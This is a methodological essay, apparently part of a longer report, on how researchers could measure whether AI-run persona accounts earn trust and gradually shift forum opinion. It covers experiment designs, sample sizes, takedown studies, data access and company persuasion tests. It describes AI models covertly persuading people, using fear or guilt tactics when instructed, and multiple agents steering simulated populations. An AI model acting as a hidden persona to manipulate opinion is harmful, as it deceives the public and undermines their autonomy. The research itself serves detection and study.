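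It takes a lot of text to show that contradictions are rare. If checkers find none in n posts, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 posts without a contradiction, but an account that posts five times a day writes only about 900 in six months. Because contradictions tend to come in runs, 3,000 posts spread across ten accounts are better evidence than 3,000 from one.

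Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire, but what matters to an operator is whether people give the account's opinion any weight. Researchers can measure this by asking for an estimate before and after the account gives its own:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (account's estimate − first estimate).

If someone expects a repair to cost £400, hears £600 from the account and settles on £450, they have moved a quarter of the way to the account's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.25. Repeating this measurement every month would show whether the weight grows. *Talk2AI* used repeated measurement of this general kind, recording trust and persuasion in four weekly conversations on one subject.

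Followers, likes and deltas are poor measures of opinion change because they come without a baseline or a control group. If 1,000 people like a post in favour of a policy, all of them may have supported the policy already, or 50 may have opposed it the week before and changed their minds, perhaps because of the post. The number of likes is the same in both cases. A delta is better evidence because the user who awards it explains what changed, but it doesn't record how far their opinion moved or whether it later moved back.

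When a survey is impossible, researchers can sometimes measure opinion from people's posts instead. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) gave each user a daily political score based on the news sites they linked to, and checked the scores against how users had described their own politics. A score like this can track one person over time, but only if that person shares news.

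### The same message from a regular or a newcomer

Velez and colleagues did not randomly assign which participants trusted their chatbot, so they could not isolate the effect of earned trust on persuasion. An experiment on a closed platform could isolate that effect.

Suitable software already exists. Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi (2026), in *VIRENA*, describe replicas of Reddit, Facebook and other platforms in which people and AI personas interact and researchers assign participants to conditions at random. *Deliberate Lab* (2025) offers an open-source platform for live sessions with any number of people and models. The experiment could run as follows:

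1. Researchers recruit people to join small forums about a shared interest, such as cycling, for six months. Participants agree to take part knowing that AI models or research staff may run some accounts, but not which ones.
2. Everyone privately answers a survey on about twenty public questions. The experiment will later raise one of them.
3. Each forum has one persona account from the first day. A model runs it in a random half of the forums, and a trained employee runs it in the rest.
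4. For five months the accounts discuss ordinary subjects, while monthly surveys ask participants how much they trust various members.
5. In the sixth month a second persona account joins each forum, under the same kind of control as the first. A random draw decides whether the established account, the new one or neither posts a prepared message on the chosen question. The wording is the same everywhere.
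6. Participants repeat the survey the next day, a month later and three months later.
7. The researchers explain what they did, and participants can withdraw their data.

The effect of earned trust is the average opinion in forums where the established account posted the message, minus the average in forums where the new account posted it. Every forum has had an established account for five months, so the two groups differ only in which account posted the message. The forums with no message show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

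The same data would show whether a model earns as much useful trust as a person does:

(established − new, run by a model) − (established − new, run by a person).

Estimating this difference as precisely as the overall gap between established and new accounts requires four times as many people. A study that can recruit enough people to answer only one of the two questions should therefore drop the human-run accounts.

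Warning participants that some accounts are artificial may make them more guarded than real forum members, which would lead the study to understate the value of trust. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) avoided this problem by deceiving participants. They downloaded an app called Spark Social and believed they were testing a new network with other users, but AI bots ran the accounts in their feeds. Neither approach can measure how well accounts would survive on a real platform, because a closed platform lacks the real one's detection systems.

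### Randomising whole communities

The experiment above tests one message, but an operator also hopes that members will influence one another. A study that assigns individuals at random can miss this influence because it also reaches the comparison group. The surveys of people who saw Russian accounts could have missed it for the same reason. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes an experiment that reduced the reshared posts in people's feeds and found no effect on polarised opinions. Because the experiment changed individual feeds, it could not show what would happen if everyone around a person saw the change too.

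Researchers could pair forums of similar size, subject and starting opinion, then toss a coin to decide which forum in each pair receives persona accounts. After several months, they would survey all members of both forums in each pair, including those who never post.

A second random draw could isolate the members whom the account never reached directly. Simply picking out people who never spoke to it would not work, since they may have avoided it because they disliked its views. On a closed platform, the software could hide the account from a random half of the members in each forum that has one. The indirect effect would then be

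average opinion of members who could not see the account − average opinion in forums without one.

The software would also have to hide direct replies to the account, or half the forum would see people apparently talking to nobody.

The study should also vary the number of accounts. In a simulation in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 5 or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect on the simulated population's opinion, 40 had some, and 80 and 160 had progressively more. Real forums may have no such threshold, but if they do, a study with one account in each forum would show no effect even though a larger group of accounts could shift opinion.

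*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of a simpler kind of influence on Reddit. Accounts that appeared to be people or bots gave users symbolic awards, and the researchers tracked the recipients' behaviour and whether it spread to others. They conclude that users may be resilient to simple manipulation of this kind, but not necessarily to schemes that simulate human conversation.

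### How many people a study needs

A realistic shift to look for is 1 point on a 100-point scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect of hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' study is about 0.85 points. Participants who trusted the chatbot moved about 1 point more than the others, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Even a 1-point shift in opinion could matter in a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, shifting everyone by 1 point in the same direction moves about 1.6 per cent of people across the midpoint.

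Researchers conventionally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Since the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many people.

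Randomising whole communities takes more, because members of one forum tend to resemble each other and so each adds less new information. The intra-class correlation measures this as the share of all variation in opinion that lies between forums. With 50 members per forum and a correlation of 0.02, the number has to rise by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98,

to about 19,400 people in each group, or roughly 390 forums. With 500 members per forum the factor would be 10.98 and each group would need about 108,000 people. Many small forums are therefore far better than a few large ones.

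Researchers could reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's answers before the study. If those answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the answers afterward, the 9,800 falls to about 3,500. Researchers could also have the accounts argue for a policy in half the forums and against it in the other half. If both sides were equally persuasive, the groups would end up 2 points apart, which takes a quarter as many people to detect, or about 97 forums of 50 in each group. Dropouts increase the number of people needed, and they bias the results if the people the account annoyed are the most likely to leave.

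Most studies that found no effect were much too small to detect a 1-point shift. With 700 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier opinions, a study would detect it only about 12 per cent of the time. The estimated shift would have to be at least 2.6 points to be significant, so published significant estimates would be too large. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 1,422 people received the hidden persuasion and 1,738 did not. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect a shift of about 2.5 points, and adjusting for earlier opinions would make smaller shifts detectable.

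A null result can still rule out larger effects, so the range of effects a study excludes is more useful than a finding of "no significant effect". For example, Eady and colleagues' limit of 0.2 standard deviations would be 5 points on this scale, so gradual steering could shift opinion by a few points and still fall within it.

### Takedown dates as natural experiments

When a platform removes an operation's accounts, their influence ends on a known date. If the accounts were sustaining support for some view, that support should weaken afterwards. In the *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* simulation, opinion moved rapidly back toward its original level after the researchers removed 80 agents.

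A study of a real takedown would have five steps:

1. Obtain the list of removed accounts and the date of each removal.
2. Find the communities where they were active, and similar communities where they were not.
3. Estimate opinion in both sets every week for several months before and after, using only real members' posts.
4. Check that the two sets had been moving in parallel before the takedown.
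5. Compare the changes in the two sets.

Suppose that average support for a policy falls from 54 to 51 in the affected communities and from 50 to 49 in the others, comparing the two months before the takedown with the two months after. The estimated effect of the removal is

(51 − 54) − (49 − 50) = −2 points.

Step four is essential because if the gap between the two sets had already been closing by 1 point a month, it would have closed by 2 points anyway, and the takedown would explain none of the change.

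Buntain and Snegovaya's study shows how hard this is when a takedown coincides with major news. They followed American Twitter users before and after 8 January 2021, when Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts, two days after the attack on the Capitol. The suspensions affected the whole platform, so no unaffected Twitter users were left for comparison. The researchers used similar Reddit accounts to account for the effect of the news, but doubted that the two platforms had been following parallel trends. They instead modelled each user's trend before the event and looked for a break in it.

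Users became more extreme at first and then drifted toward the centre, but the long-term drift did not appear on Reddit. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts were no longer active, and these were more likely to belong to conservatives. A small operation would be easier to study in some ways, because most communities on the platform would have had no contact with its accounts.

Researchers can also check for effects where there should be none. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* examined the shutdown of Parler, a network popular with the American right. Users' activity on mainstream sites, which the shutdown should not have affected, barely changed, but their use of other fringe sites rose enough to offset most of the lost activity on Parler. Researchers who tracked only the affected community could mistake departures for changes of opinion.

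Large takedowns are also rare. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* instead used Twitter's monthly counts of suspended accounts and accounted for lasting differences between communities. These counts include many small removals, but they are platform-wide and do not show which community lost which account.

Even a well-designed takedown study could miss successful steering. If the accounts had persuaded members so thoroughly that the members now persuaded each other, removing the accounts would change nothing, just as if the accounts had never had any influence. Studying the weeks after the accounts arrived, as well as the weeks after they left, would help to distinguish the two cases.

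### Getting the data

Platforms often withhold even the dates when they removed accounts. Almond and colleagues wanted to use the removal of Russian accounts in this way, but they had to infer the dates because Twitter did not disclose when it blocked each account, or whether it blocked all the accounts in a given announcement at the same time.

Platform data has become harder to get since then. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

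European law now gives researchers access to platform data, at least in principle. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data. For anything else, such as removal dates or records of who saw a post, they need approval from a national regulator. To get it, they must meet seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a project about systemic risks in the EU.

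Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none in September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), a report on a talk by Katrin Weller. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened in October 2025 and learned the following February that it had failed five of the seven conditions.

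The law covers only services with more than 45 million users in the EU. It excludes small independent forums, where a persona that builds trust slowly is probably most likely to succeed, although researchers could ask their owners for help.

A large platform could run a community-level experiment itself. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that outside researchers can suggest such experiments but need the platform's approval to run them, and that platforms usually do not tell users they are taking part. A company also has little commercial reason to find out whether fake accounts have been steering its users.

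### What AI companies test

AI companies test persuasion to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published example. In it, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, investment or health supplement from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results measure the model's effect compared with one-sided text, not its total effect.

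The study also tested whether people would act on their views. On public policy, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on whether they donated part of their bonus. A study of persona accounts would need a similar test, since people give up nothing by agreeing in a survey.

When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained one, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions were often about equally effective, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor way to predict changes in opinion. Results also differed between subjects, and between India and the other two countries. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that models' rankings on one manipulation task did not carry over to others. A low score on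 one test therefore gives little assurance about how a model would behave in a forum.

The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that they tested one-to-one conversations and did not assess models as tools for influence campaigns. Their evaluation covers the fourth link of the chain, changing individual minds, but only in a single sitting. It does not test whether a model can maintain a lasting identity or earn trust, or how members influence one another.

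Companies disagree on whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably cause severe harm as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning is weaker for gradual steering, because people can't respond to a slow change that nobody is measuring.

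OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside three other risks, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Those rules apply to influence operations, which a test of single conversations does not cover, but they cannot measure how well a persona account would work.

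### Deception and debriefing

Any experiment with persona accounts has to hide which accounts are invented, because participants who knew would not trust them. Researchers usually ask people to agree in advance to some details being withheld, and then explain everything afterwards. The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView did not get that advance agreement.

The DeepMind researchers told participants about charities, investment funds and supplements that did not exist, then explained the truth in a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz. A leftover belief in an imaginary supplement can do little harm. A lasting change in someone's political opinions could do more, so a forum study might instead test opinions about the forum's own rules, such as whether to allow advertising. That would be safer, but people probably hold such opinions less firmly than political ones, so the results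 might not carry over to politics.

Timing the debriefing is harder, because to find out whether a change lasts for three months, researchers must leave people uninformed about the experiment for three months. Using only true statements, and arguing each side in equal numbers of forums, would limit the harm in the meantime. The researchers could also explain the experiment to a random half of the forums immediately after the first survey. Comparing the two halves later would show whether debriefing had undone the change, which few studies check.

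After six months, a quiz would not be enough, because some participants may have come to regard the persona as a friend. Learning that a model wrote every message could hurt them or make them distrust people they meet online. The researchers should warn participants of this risk before they join, and should stay available afterwards.

Even a careful debriefing in an existing public forum would miss most of the people affected, because researchers cannot identify everyone who read a post without replying. Experiments that insert persona accounts should therefore use purpose-built forums where everyone has agreed to take part. Takedown studies examine deception that operators have already carried out, so researchers do not need to deceive anyone. But these studies use posts from people who never agreed to be studied, so researchers should publish results for whole communities, not individual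 members.
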